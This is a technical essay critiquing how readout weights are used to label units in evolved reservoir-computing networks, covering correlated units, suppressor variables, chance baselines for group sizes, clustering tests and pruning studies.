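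cos θ = Σ_i w_Ei w_Ii / (‖w_E‖ ‖w_I‖)

Only units with nonzero readout weights to both outputs contribute to the numerator of the cosine. The cosine will be well above zero if these shared units mostly push E and I in the same direction, but it may be close to zero, even with a large shared group, if as much weight pushes them in opposite directions. The sign ambiguity of tanh units doesn't affect the cosine, because flipping a unit's sign reverses both of its readout weights and leaves their product unchanged.

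A stronger test would remove E's readout direction from the reservoir at every time step. As with groups of units, removing it only at the readout would give a baseline. Any damage to I beyond that baseline would mean that the reservoir uses E's direction to produce I.

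## Do readout weights identify a role when units are correlated?

The readout fit corrects for overlap between units, so a correlated unit's weight, and therefore its label, depends on which other units the output can read.

### Identical units

Suppose a target is the sum of two unrelated signals, s and q, with equal variance. Ten units each have activity equal to s, and an eleventh has activity equal to q. Any ten weights that add up to 1 will reproduce s. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when the ten weights are equal. The squares of ten weights of 0.1 add up to 0.1, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty ten times as large. With a small penalty, each of the ten units therefore gets a weight of about 0.1 and the eleventh gets about 1.

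With a cut-off of 0.3, all ten units are peripheral, although together they supply half of the output's variance. If only three units carried s, each would have a weight of 0.33, which counts as large.

The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, doesn't favour an equal split. Ten weights of 0.1 incur the same penalty as one weight of 1, so the algorithm may put all the weight on one unit, and that unit may differ between outputs. If outputs E and I both depend on s, the fit for E could use unit 1 and the fit for I could use unit 2. Unit 1 would then be classified as E-specific and unit 2 as I-specific, even though their activities are identical.

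Yadav used ridge regression, but the evolved reservoirs could contain such pairs for another reason. If E can read the first of two matching units but not the second, and the reverse is true for I, the random draw of connections determines the units' labels.

### Nearly identical units

When units are similar but not identical, the data do determine the weights, but often poorly. For a fit without a penalty, the sampling variance of unit i's weight is

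Var(w_i) = σ² / (n Var(r_i) (1 − R_i²))

Here σ² is the variance of the output's error, n is the number of independent data points, and R_i² is the share of unit i's variance that a weighted sum of the other units can predict. If two units have a correlation of 0.99, the weight's variance is about 50 times what it would be for uncorrelated units, because 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50, and its standard error is about seven times as large.

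Checking only pairwise correlations can miss linear dependence among three or more units. If r₁ and r₂ are uncorrelated with equal variance and r₃ = r₁ + r₂, no two units have a correlation above 0.71. But any two predict the third perfectly, so the data cannot determine the weights.

Similar units can also have large weights that cancel. Take two units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, both with a weight of 0.5. Raising the first weight by c and lowering the second by c changes the output by c(r₁ − r₂), and the variance of r₁ − r₂ is only 0.02. If the weights become 1 and 0, the variance of this change is about 0.5% of the output's variance. If they become 1.5 and −0.5, it is about 2%. At a correlation of 0.9999, weights of 5.5 and −4.5 would bring it to only 0.5%. Each unit's contribution would then be several times as large as the output, so measuring importance by weight times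 activity would make both units look very important.

The penalty limits such cancellation, but it also affects the labels. In the next table, the target is exactly r₁, and the two units again have variance 1 and correlation 0.99. The penalty is λ divided by the number of time steps, and the last column gives the squared error as a share of the target's variance.

| Penalty | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Unit 2, scaled | Error |
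|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.64% |

With a cut-off of 0.3, unit 2's weight counts as small in the first two rows and large in the last two. The error stays below 1% in every row, so a researcher would have little reason to prefer one label to the other based on prediction accuracy.

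### How serious is this in reservoirs?

The problem is well known in reservoir computing, and *Deep-ESN* (2017) attributes it to redundant reservoir states. *OpenPRC* (2026), a software framework for physical reservoirs, measures it with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the units' covariance matrix. When this number is large, a little noise in the target can greatly change weights fitted without a penalty. In *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*, Lukoševičius (2012) warns that large readout weights rely on and amplify tiny differences between units. The best penalty can vary by many orders of magnitude, so Lukoševičius recommends using validation data to choose it separately for each reservoir.

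Measurements show that the states of physical reservoirs can be highly redundant. *A high-performance deep reservoir computing experimentally demonstrated with ion-gating reservoirs* (2023) describes a device with 800 readable states, about 400 of which added no new dimensions. Removing the most correlated states reduced the error until about 300 remained, and removing more made performance sharply worse. In *Adaptive Sensing of Continuous Physical Systems for Machine Learning* (2026), correlations between the points read by an ordinary linear readout clustered near 1 and −1.

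More data may not help. *How more data can hurt* (2024) studied next-generation reservoir computing, which replaces the recurrent units with features calculated from present and past inputs. The condition number of the feature matrix was typically around 10¹⁰, and the matrix remained ill-conditioned as the training set grew. The ill-conditioning came from combining the features of the present state with the remaining features, not from either group alone.

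Lu and Winkler (2025), in *Regularisation and the least squares problem*, give some reason to doubt that readout weights are usually unstable. For many time series and a wide range of reservoir settings, they found that small changes in the target caused only small relative changes in the unpenalised weights. They argue that researchers should not add a penalty in these cases, because it can move the weights far from the exact solution. Their measure of sensitivity is

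η = ‖X⁺‖ ‖y‖ / ‖w‖

where y is the target over time, w is the list of fitted weights, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix of activities, which turns a target into weights. A value near 1 means that the weights are stable.

This correction is useful because a large condition number alone does not prove that the weights are unreliable, but it gives limited support to the labels. The numerator of η is the greatest length w could have for any target of the same size, so η is close to 1 only when the weights are nearly as large as they can be. Lu and Winkler hold the activities fixed while they vary the target. Large weights that depend on tiny differences between units can therefore be stable in that test but still very sensitive to changes in the activities.

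### A large weight on a unit without the signal

A weight can also be misleading when the data determine it perfectly. Suppose r₁ = s + n and r₂ = n, where s is the signal the output should reproduce and n is unrelated noise. The best readout is r₁ − r₂, which equals s. Unit 2 gets a weight as large in magnitude as unit 1's, although its activity contains no information about s.

This example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), who were concerned that researchers were treating large weights as evidence of where the brain processes something. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the other only 0.04, but combining them raises the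 correlation to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights filters, because they specify how to extract a signal from a mixture. They contrast them with activation patterns, which specify how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a network with several outputs, the formula that turns filters into patterns is

A = C_r W_outᵀ C_y⁻¹

C_r is the covariance matrix of the units' activities, and C_y is that of the fitted outputs. With a single output ŷ, unit i's entry is simply

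a_i = Cov(r_i, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the example, ŷ equals s. Unit 1's covariance with s equals the variance of s, so its entry in the pattern is 1. Unit 2's covariance with s is zero, so its entry is 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), while the filter is (1, −1).

When the outputs are uncorrelated with one another and the units are too, a unit's pattern entry is its weight times its variance, divided by the output's variance. Otherwise the entry and the weight can differ greatly. In ordinary least squares, a unit's covariance with the fitted output equals its covariance with the target, so adding another unit to the readout changes the existing entries only by a common factor. This makes patterns more stable than weights, but it also means that, for a single output, a researcher could learn everything they contain by comparing each unit with the target separately.

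Haufe and colleagues tested both on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The table shows the correlation between the true pattern and the weights from three versions of logistic regression.

| Penalty on the weights | Correlation with true pattern |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Absolute size | 0.65 |
| Squared size | 0.76 |

The patterns calculated from these weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. A penalty brought the weights closer to the truth, but all three versions still put large weights on an area with no signal. Those weights were very stable across datasets, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem.

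### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a variable like r₂ a suppressor, because it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, a model that predicts the disease may still need age as an input, because normal blood pressure rises with age.

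They report that many popular methods for explaining models assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients and, for some performance measures, Shapley values. Ablation does too, since removing the suppressor makes the prediction worse. In the example above, silencing unit 2 returns the noise to the output. The unit's contribution, −n, also varies as much as the noise does. Unit 2 therefore counts as important by its contribution and by the effect of removing it, as well as by its weight.

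Later work has adapted patterns to nonlinear models. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies them to hidden units, using the covariance between each unit's activity and a concept to find the direction that represents the concept. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) approximates a model near one input with a linear model, then converts the linear model's weights into a pattern. On a benchmark of artificial images, this method gave less importance to irrelevant features than other methods did. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) instead examines transforming the features so that they are no longer correlated. The drawback for hidden units is that each transformed unit is a mixture of the original ones, so the labels would apply to the mixtures instead of the original units.

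### The evolved reservoirs

Yadav's reservoirs are likely to contain strongly correlated units, because a single input drives all the activity. If the units that receive the stimulus directly had no connections with other units, then at a leak rate of 0.2 each unit's activity would move a fifth of the way towards a fixed level at every step of a pulse, and decay by a fifth at every step afterwards. Only the level would differ between units, so for pulses of one height, the activities of any two would have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

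Pulses of different heights weaken this match because the tanh function levels off sooner for units with stronger input. The recurrent connections weaken it further, but Yadav scaled them to a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) of only 0.2, compared with 0.9 in Enel and colleagues' reservoir. In a linear approximation without the gains, every independent component of the activity shrinks to between 0.76 and 0.84 of its size at each step, so the components fade at similar rates.

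The growth algorithm discourages exact duplicates, because a new unit must reduce both errors. But the required improvement may be tiny, since Yadav lists an error precision of six digits. A unit that differs only slightly from existing units could still be added if the readout amplifies the difference.

The ridge penalty, λ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, does little to prevent this. Ridge regression halves the weight along a component of the activity when that component's squared values add up to λ over the training data. Yadav reports five training amplitudes with 3,000 steps each, or 15,000 in total. The penalty therefore substantially affects only components with a typical size of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ or less, while a tanh unit's activity can reach 1.

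A small penalty is reasonable for prediction here because the simulated data contain no noise. Even so, Sedehi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising and Reconstruction of Nonlinear Dynamics using Truncated Reservoir Computing*, chose the penalty by cross-validation from a range of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10²⁰. The study of evolved reservoirs does not compare penalties or report the correlations between units, so it is unclear how many of its labels depend on the penalty.

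Suppression could also affect what the labels mean. Suppose one unit's activity is E + I and another's is E. Output I can then recover its target by subtracting the second unit from the first. If output E does not read the second unit, that unit is labelled I-specific, although its activity follows the excitatory population exactly.

Patterns would identify this unit correctly, but covariances alone can be misleading when the outputs are correlated, as E and I probably are. If both outputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the unit has a covariance of 1 with E and 0.9 with I, which makes it look shared. The full formula corrects for the correlation and gives entries of 1 and 0. But this correction is itself a regression on two correlated variables, so its results become unstable as E and I become more correlated.

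### What the weight still gets right

A defender of readout labels can reply that a weight correctly shows how this readout uses a unit and was never meant to show what information the unit carries. In the noise example, the output subtracts unit 2's activity, so pruning the unit makes the output worse. A pattern would be the wrong guide for pruning. It can also be large for a unit that no output reads, because the unit follows the same input as the others.

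This reply is right about the suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues themselves accept that different questions need different explanations, and that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs to know which ones the model uses. The reply works less well for nearly identical units. Their weights still describe the fitted readout, but another readout with almost the same output could give them different labels. Labels support a claim about the reservoir or the task only if most good readouts share them.

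The reply also limits what Yadav can infer. "I-specific" can mean that a unit's readout weight to output I is much stronger than its weight to output E. But Yadav also explains the number of I-specific units by the demands of representing the inhibitory population. That explanation concerns the information in the units' activity, which the weights alone cannot establish.

### Checking the labels

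Researchers can test how far the labels depend on the fit without growing or running any new reservoirs.

1. **Vary the penalty.** Refit the readout over a wide range of penalties and keep every fit whose validation error is close to the best. As Lukoševičius points out, this is cheap because the stored activities stay the same.
2. **Refit on resampled data.** Resample whole pulse sequences, since neighbouring time steps are too similar to count as independent. With Yadav's five training amplitudes, a simple version would leave out one amplitude at a time.
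3. **Report how many labels change.** Group totals can hide changes, because a unit that leaves the shared group may be replaced by another that joins it. A table of old labels against new ones would show both.
4. **Compare weights with patterns.** A large weight with a pattern entry near zero suggests a suppressor, which the first three checks can miss because its weight may be perfectly stable. A small weight with a large entry suggests that the unit carries the signal but the output gets it mostly from other units.

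## Do the groups differ from what chance and cut-offs produce?

A cut-off will sort any list of weights into groups, even a list of random numbers. In the earlier five-unit example, one unit went from shared to E-specific to peripheral as the cut-off rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Across a whole network, the choice of cut-off sets the size of every group. The sizes are informative only if they differ from those expected when a unit's weight to one output is unrelated to its weight to the other.

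### Group sizes from unrelated weights

Suppose a share p_E of the units have large weights to output E, and a share p_I have large weights to output I. If the two are independent, the expected group sizes are

shared = p_E p_I

E-specific = p_E (1 − p_I)

I-specific = p_I (1 − p_E)

peripheral = (1 − p_E)(1 − p_I)

The table applies these formulas to random weights from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with the cut-off in standard deviations.

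| Cut-off | Shared | E-specific | I-specific | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 24% | 24% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 22% | 22% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 12% | 12% | 75% |

With a cut-off of 0.8 standard deviations, random numbers produce what looks like a sensible division of labour. The output-specific groups are the least informative, because any cut-off between about 0.36 and 1.09 standard deviations puts 20% to 25% of the units in each of them. Over the same range, the shared group shrinks from 52% to 8% of the units.

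Scaling by the largest weight, as in the simple rule described earlier, does not solve the problem. Among 66 Gaussian weights, the largest is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, so a cut-off of 0.3 times the largest is close to the 0.8 row. Among 1,000 weights, the largest is about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and the same rule classifies nearly half the units as peripheral instead of a third, although the weights come from the same distribution.

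Other rules have different chance baselines. For example, one could set aside units with small weights overall, then call a unit shared if its two weight sizes, plotted as a point, lie at an angle of 30° to 60° from the horizontal axis. Independent Gaussian weights are spread evenly over all angles, so this rule would divide the remaining units into three equal groups.

### The evolved reservoirs

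Yadav does not compare the reported group sizes with chance, but the sizes allow a rough calculation. Output E has strong readout weights from 39% of the units (19% E-specific plus 20% shared), and output I has them from 43% (23% I-specific plus 20% shared).

| Group | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| E-specific | 22% | 19% |
| I-specific | 26% | 23% |
| Shared | 17% | 20% |
| Peripheral | 35% | 38% |

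The shared group is about three percentage points larger than expected, or two units in a network of 66. The other groups differ from expectation by the same amount because the totals for each output are fixed. In a single network, random pairing would make the shared count vary by about two units. An excess of two units in each of ten runs would be stronger evidence, since the standard error of the average would be only about 0.6 units. There may be a small real excess, but most of the reported division is what independence predicts.

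Averaging over runs could also create an excess that no single network has. If some networks have many large weights to each output and others have few, the average shared group will be bigger than the product of the average shares for the two outputs. To explain the full three-point excess, the two shares would have to rise and fall together across networks with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Yadav describes the composition as remarkably consistent, so averaging probably explains only part of the excess.

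The calculation works without Yadav's unstated cut-offs but assumes that Yadav judged each weight separately. If "primarily" instead refers to the balance between the two weights, the angle rule is a better comparison. With 38% of units classed as peripheral, that rule would put about 21% of all units in each of the other groups, very close to the reported figures.

Even a real excess might not come from the coupling between the two populations. The growth algorithm might favour units that both outputs can read, whatever the targets, because a candidate must reduce both errors.

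The consistency of the proportions, which Yadav takes as a sign that they reflect the task, could also come from random assignment. If every unit had the same fixed chances of joining each group in every run, the counts would still vary because of luck and differences in network size. The expected standard deviations are 4.5 for E-specific units, 5.1 for I-specific units and 4.9 for shared units, compared with reported values of 4.2, 4.5 and 6.3. Differences of this size are unremarkable with only ten runs.

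### What selection changed in the earlier study

A comparison with unselected networks would be more informative than a calculation from averages. Yadav and colleagues made such a comparison when they introduced the growth method, using seven tasks that ranged from turning a sine wave into a cosine to predicting a chaotic system. They tested the full method, growth without pruning, growth that ignored performance, and ordinary random networks. In every case, a new unit had a 50% chance of receiving the input and, independently, a 50% chance of being open to the readout.

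| Type of network | Open to the readout | Open to the readout and receiving the input |
|---|---|---|
| Random, or grown without regard to performance | about 50% | about 25% |
| Selected additions, no pruning | about 58% | about 29% |
| Selected additions and pruning | about 74% | about 40% |

The rise from 50% to 74% is good evidence that selection favours units the readout can use. The 40% of units with both roles is almost exactly what independence predicts once the readout share has risen, because 53% of the units in the fully evolved networks received the input, and 53% of 74% is 39%. Yadav and colleagues also interpret the 40% as a preference for units with both roles. These averages over tasks don't support that, though they could hide a preference in some tasks.

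The 2026 study has no comparable controls, although Yadav notes that a typical evolved network had a greater proportion of output units than its seed. If each output could read 74% of the units, and the two sets were independent, only 7% of all units would be closed to both outputs, compared with the earlier estimate of perhaps 25%. Most of the peripheral group, which contains 38% of all units, would then be units that at least one output could read, but only with small weights. Their labels, unlike those of the closed units in the group, would depend on the cut-off.

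### Are the matching signs better than luck?

Yadav's claim that the reservoirs recovered three of the Wilson-Cowan model's four signs also needs a baseline. Three was in practice the highest possible score, because the model's fourth weight is zero and an average of random weights is almost never exactly zero. The algorithm's random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the one-in-eight chance mentioned earlier is a reasonable baseline for the other three signs before selection.

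The receiving group is probably written first in the arrows in Yadav's averages, which would make the count of three correct. In Yadav's count of individual connections, those from E-specific to I-specific units tended to be excitatory in most runs, and those in the other direction tended to be inhibitory. The averages fit this pattern better if +0.073 refers to connections from E-specific to I-specific units and −0.124 to the reverse.

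The averages are close to zero, however. A new unit makes three connections on average, so a network of 66 units has about 200. If these are spread evenly, about seven link one E-specific unit to another, or about 70 over ten runs. The average of 70 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a standard error of 0.07. The E→E average of +0.024 is only a third of that, so its sign could easily be due to chance. By the same estimate, +0.073 is about one standard error from zero and −0.124 about two. The average furthest from zero, at 2.4 standard errors, is the −0.139 between I-specific units, which does not match the model.

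A better test would orient the tanh units first, as suggested earlier, but it would also have to orient the control networks in the same way, because orientation may itself create a pattern. For example, if every E-specific unit is flipped to have a positive weight to E, the units will tend to rise and fall together, and positive connections among them may become more common even in a random reservoir.

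### A stronger test of the shared group

For the simplest control, researchers can take the existing networks, keep each unit's weight to E, shuffle the weights to I among the units, and sort the units again. Repeating this several thousand times shows how many shared units to expect when each output keeps the same set of weights but the pairing is random. Researchers should do this over a range of cut-offs, since an excess of shared units at only one cut-off is weak evidence. They could also avoid cut-offs by calculating the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights to E and to I.

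Including closed units in the shuffle changes what it tests. Shuffling the weights across the whole network tests for any association, including one that arises because selection favoured units open to both outputs. Shuffling only among units open to both outputs tests whether the fit tends to give the same units large weights to both.

*INTENSE* (2026) similarly compares the observed and expected shares of neurons selective for several variables in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. The observed share was larger in all 16 pairs (p = 0.000015). Correlated variables can make a neuron that codes for one variable seem to code for two, so *INTENSE* also measures how often its method makes this mistake on synthetic neurons known to code for only one. The same concern applies to E and I, which probably rise and fall together.

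Even a clear excess over the shuffled networks would not prove that the outputs share a computation, because low-gain units and nearly identical units can also have large weights to both outputs. Two sets of control reservoirs can help explain the groups. The first should grow to the same size by accepting every candidate, with the readout fitted to E and I as usual. If its groups match those in the evolved reservoirs, selection is not needed to explain them. The second should go through full selection, but with targets from two populations that receive the same pulses and do not affect each other. If about 20% of the units are still shared, the tight coupling in the Wilson-Cowan model cannot be the reason.

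Cells can be weakly selective even in untrained networks with random connections. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties of large populations of neurons* (2019) simulated 14 networks of excitatory and inhibitory cells that received low- or high-frequency pulses. It measured selectivity by how well a single cell's activity distinguished the two frequencies, from 0 (chance) to 0.5 (perfect). The cells averaged 0.04, with a range of 0.02 to 0.07 across networks, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 in recorded neurons.

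### Do the units form distinct types?

Even if the shared group were larger than chance would produce, its units might not be a distinct type. Weights could vary smoothly from favouring E to favouring I, with no gap between groups. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether neurons fall into categories, and their methods could be applied to hidden units.

Results differ between studies. In rats making decisions based on several senses, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, found that task variables and response patterns were distributed randomly across neurons in the posterior parietal cortex. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found distinct groups of neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, each corresponding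 to a variable such as confidence in a decision. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* also found groups in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. That study tried two to eight clusters and also tested the method on synthetic data.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, applied a single four-step test across the mouse cortex. They used recordings of about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions, all made during the same decision task, and described each neuron by its sensitivity to eight variables.

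1. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide a region's neurons into groups.
2. Calculate the silhouette score, which is high when neurons are close to others in their own group and far from those outside it. Choose the number of groups that gives the highest score.
3. Generate the same number of artificial neurons from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariances, and cluster them in the same way.
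4. Repeat the third step many times, and check whether the real score is higher than the artificial ones.

K-means divides even a single Gaussian, which has no clusters, into groups. In the primary visual cortex, three of the five groups it found were still visible in an artificial sample, although the real score was higher than chance. The only other regions to pass this test were the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Clusters did appear when Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from all the regions that had failed, so the test can detect groups when regions with different functions are combined.

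The study later appeared in Nature. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, co-author Stefano Fusi describes specialised neurons as exceptions. Another co-author, Liam Paninski, suggests in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that earlier studies with single electrodes could miss quieter, less selective cells. A similar bias could affect hidden units if the peripheral ones are removed before looking for clusters, because this leaves a hole in the middle of the data that can make the remaining units look more separate than they are.

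Other recent studies have found more structure. Salimian, Grier and Kaufman clustered nearly 40,000 neurons from mouse sensorimotor cortex and identified four subpopulations, each spread across all the recorded areas. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* used the ePAIRS test, which compares the angles between neurons with similar responses to those expected from a Gaussian distribution. Responses in both the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex differed significantly from the Gaussian.

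Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the tests. ePAIRS detects departures from a Gaussian distribution, and with thousands of neurons even a small departure can be significant. Posani and colleagues test whether the best division into groups is tighter than a Gaussian would give. A population could therefore differ from a Gaussian in ePAIRS without containing separate types.

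### Angles between pairs of weights

The closest parallel to sorting units by readout weight is *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022), a study of about 20,000 neurons in the frontal cortex of mice. Yang and colleagues trained the mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait, and then lick left or right. They found directions of activity that distinguished the stimulus, the choice before the lick, and the action during it. Each neuron had a weight on each direction, so its weights on any two directions gave an angle, like the angle given by a unit's weights to E and I. However, they calculated these directions from the recordings, so the weights are not connections to an output.

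For comparison, Yang and colleagues created synthetic neurons whose responses were random mixtures of the same patterns. The synthetic neurons' angles were spread evenly, while the real neurons' angles peaked near 0° and 90° for stimulus and choice (P = 0.0018) and for action paired with either of them (P < 0.00001). Some real neurons had angles near 45°, so the populations overlapped. For choice and ramping, a gradual rise in activity before the lick, the angles did not differ significantly from those of the random mixtures (P = 0.19), and the researchers concluded that the same neurons carry both signals.

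This method needs no cut-off, but peaks near 0° and 90° can also come from independent weights. Independent weights give evenly spread angles only if they follow a Gaussian distribution. If most weights are close to zero and a few are large, few units will have two large weights, so most units with any large weight will be near one axis. Yang and colleagues infer from the peaks that a neuron that codes one variable is less likely to contribute to another. The absence of peaks for choice and ramping is some evidence against explaining the peaks by independent but uneven weights, since very uneven choice weights should have produced peaks there too. Shuffling one set of weights among the neurons would test that explanation directly, because the shuffled data would keep any peaks caused by uneven weights.

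Yadav's reservoirs would almost certainly have such peaks. When each output can read a random half of the candidates, those that at least one output can read divide into three equal groups: a third are open only to E, a third only to I, and a third to both. Two thirds of them therefore have angles fixed at exactly 0° or 90° before the readout is fitted. A cluster test on the whole network could easily detect this pattern, and the effect of the random draw would then be mistaken for distinct E-specific and I-specific types.

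The test should therefore use only units that both outputs can read. A network of 66 units would have about 16 of these if each output can read half the units, and about 36 if each can read 74%. Posani and colleagues required at least 50 neurons in a region, so a single reservoir would probably be too small. Pooling the ten runs would give roughly 165 to 360 units. The weights should first be scaled within each network so that differences between runs are not mistaken for differences between types.

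## Are weakly read units really peripheral?

A unit with small readout weights can still matter because it is very active or because it is one of several similar units that contribute to the output together. In a recurrent network, it can also matter by driving other units that feed into the outputs.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose the input reaches only unit a, which drives unit b with a weight of 0.9, and the output reads only b, with a weight of 1. Unit a has a readout weight of 0, so it is classified as peripheral. Yet silencing unit a leaves b without any input, and the output falls to zero.

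Calculating the total effect of each unit takes these indirect routes into account. In a linear network with a constant input u, the hidden activity settles at r = W r + u, whatever the leak rate. Solving for r gives r = (I − W)⁻¹u. If w_out is the row of readout weights, the total effects are

t = w_out (I − W)⁻¹

Adding a constant 1 to a unit's input raises the output by that unit's entry in t. The entry also equals the effect of a one-step pulse, summed over all later steps. In the example, the rows of W are (0, 0) and (0.9, 0), and those of (I − W)⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying (0, 1) by the second matrix gives total effects of (0.9, 1).

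When the spectral radius of W is below 1, the inverse can be written as a sum:

(I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …

The first term gives the direct readout, the second adds paths through one recurrent connection, the third adds paths through two, and so on.

A unit's total effect differs slightly from the output lost by silencing it. If unit i lies on a loop, the effect of extra input to it also comes back around the loop. Silencing the unit lowers the output by t_i r_i / m_ii, where m_ii is the unit's diagonal entry in (I − W)⁻¹. The losses from different units can overlap: in the chain, silencing either unit removes the whole output, so the two losses add up to twice the output.

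The formula is exact only for linear networks. With tanh units, researchers can replace W with DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the activation function at one moment. The slope is 1 when a unit's incoming sum is 0, 0.42 at a sum of 1, and 0.07 at a sum of 2. The effect of a path through a strongly driven unit can therefore fall almost to zero and recover when the input changes. The approximation works for small changes in activity, but silencing a unit is often a large change.

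A small spectral radius usually weakens long paths, because the powers of W eventually shrink at a rate set by the radius. At a radius of 0.2, each extra connection leaves roughly a fifth of the effect, so three connections leave less than 1%. At 0.9, three connections would leave 73%. But the spectral radius depends only on loops. The chain from a to b has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero, yet 90% of a's signal reaches b.

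Yadav's evolved reservoirs have a spectral radius of 0.2. If each unit has about three incoming connections with random weights between −1 and 1, the radius before scaling is about 1, so scaling reduces a typical weight from 0.5 to 0.1. Even short indirect paths should then be fairly weak, but they could still matter because the error target was only 0.5% of each output's variance. An indirect contribution with a tenth of the output's standard deviation accounts for 1% of its variance, which is twice the error target.

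### Why so many peripheral units survived

About 38% of the units in these reservoirs were peripheral, making this the largest of the four groups. This is surprising because Yadav describes pruning as producing "a compact network retaining only task-relevant nodes". If that description is right, more than a third of the task-relevant units have small readout weights or none.

Surviving pruning is weak evidence that a unit is useful. In a network of 66 units, each round of pruning tries at most 13 deletions, chosen at random, so about four fifths of the units go untested. If the network stayed the same size, five rounds would miss about a third of the units, and ten rounds about a ninth. Units added late would go through fewer rounds.

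A unit that survived an attempted deletion must have mattered at least slightly at the time, because removing it raised the error. But the rise could have been tiny, and units added later could have made the unit redundant.

The entry test provides some further evidence. New units that neither output can read had to reduce both errors through other units, so they are the best candidates for an important indirect role. However, Yadav evaluated each network with only one random initialisation. If that initialisation changed between evaluations, a useless unit could have passed the test by chance, especially with up to 25 candidates at each step.

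The 25 units in the starting network never had to pass the entry test. The average peripheral group also has about 25 units. This may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check how many of the peripheral units were there from the start. If most of them were, many could be leftovers that pruning never tested.

Researchers could test directly whether weakly read units are peripheral by deleting each one in turn. They could also cut only the unit's readout connections and, separately, only its outgoing connections to other hidden units. If the second cut reduces performance more, the unit contributes mainly through other hidden units.

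### What happens when researchers prune reservoirs

Yadav and Stender (2025), in *Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks*, tested deletions more thoroughly. They started with random reservoirs of 50 units, half of which the output could read. At each step they picked a random quarter of the units, tried removing each one and refitting the readout, and then deleted the unit whose removal gave the lowest error. They ran 50 trials on each of five tasks.

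Pruning raised the share of units with a readout connection above one half on every task, while the share of units that received the input stayed at about one half. The deleted units were mainly disconnected or dead ends. This supports calling some unread units peripheral, since a unit that drives no other unit and has no readout connection cannot affect the output.

But many unread units remained in the best networks, which had about 40 units or slightly fewer on average. If the output could read 25 of the original 50 units, a network of 40 must still contain at least 15 that it could not read. Deleting more of them evidently did not help, although the search was greedy and selected the best network by test error.

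Haluszczynski, Aumeier and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing network size and improving prediction stability of reservoir computing*, ranked units by their largest absolute readout weight to any output, removed some of them and refitted the readout. Their reservoirs had 200 units, three outputs and a spectral radius of 0.17, close to that of the evolved reservoirs. Removing the units with the largest weights improved predictions of a chaotic system overall and made unusually bad predictions rarer, although they had expected these units to matter most.

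This result is stronger evidence about large weights than about small ones. The ridge penalty was only 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, so some large weights may have amplified tiny differences between similar units. The reservoir also received its own predictions as input, so amplified errors could build up. Yadav's reservoirs have a similarly small penalty but no such feedback, so their most strongly read units may be less harmful.

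Other methods ignore the readout altogether. Sedehi and colleagues rank units for removal by their average activity, its variance and three measures of their position in the network. Laudari and Adhikari (2026), in *Rethinking Reservoir Pruning*, instead measure how strongly a unit takes part in the reservoir's changes from one step to the next. For each time step, they calculate

J(t) = (1 − a)I + aD(t)W

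which describes how a small change in activity now affects activity at the next step. They average JᵀJ over time, find the directions in which changes have the largest effect, and keep the units that contribute most to those directions.

They used this method, dynamical mode pruning, to reduce reservoirs from 1,000 units to 800, and compared it with random removal. The table gives the average error over ten runs, divided by the standard deviation of the target. A value of 1 is no better than always predicting the target's average.

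| Data | Full reservoir | Random removal | Dynamical mode pruning | Runs better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackey-Glass | 0.409 | 0.451 | 0.402 | 9 of 10 |
| Solar radiation | 0.899 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 5 of 10 |
| Electricity | 1.107 | 0.888 | 0.885 | 6 of 10 |
| Wind | 1.212 | 1.066 | 1.066 | 5 of 10 |
| Temperature | 1.308 | 1.142 | 1.132 | 6 of 10 |

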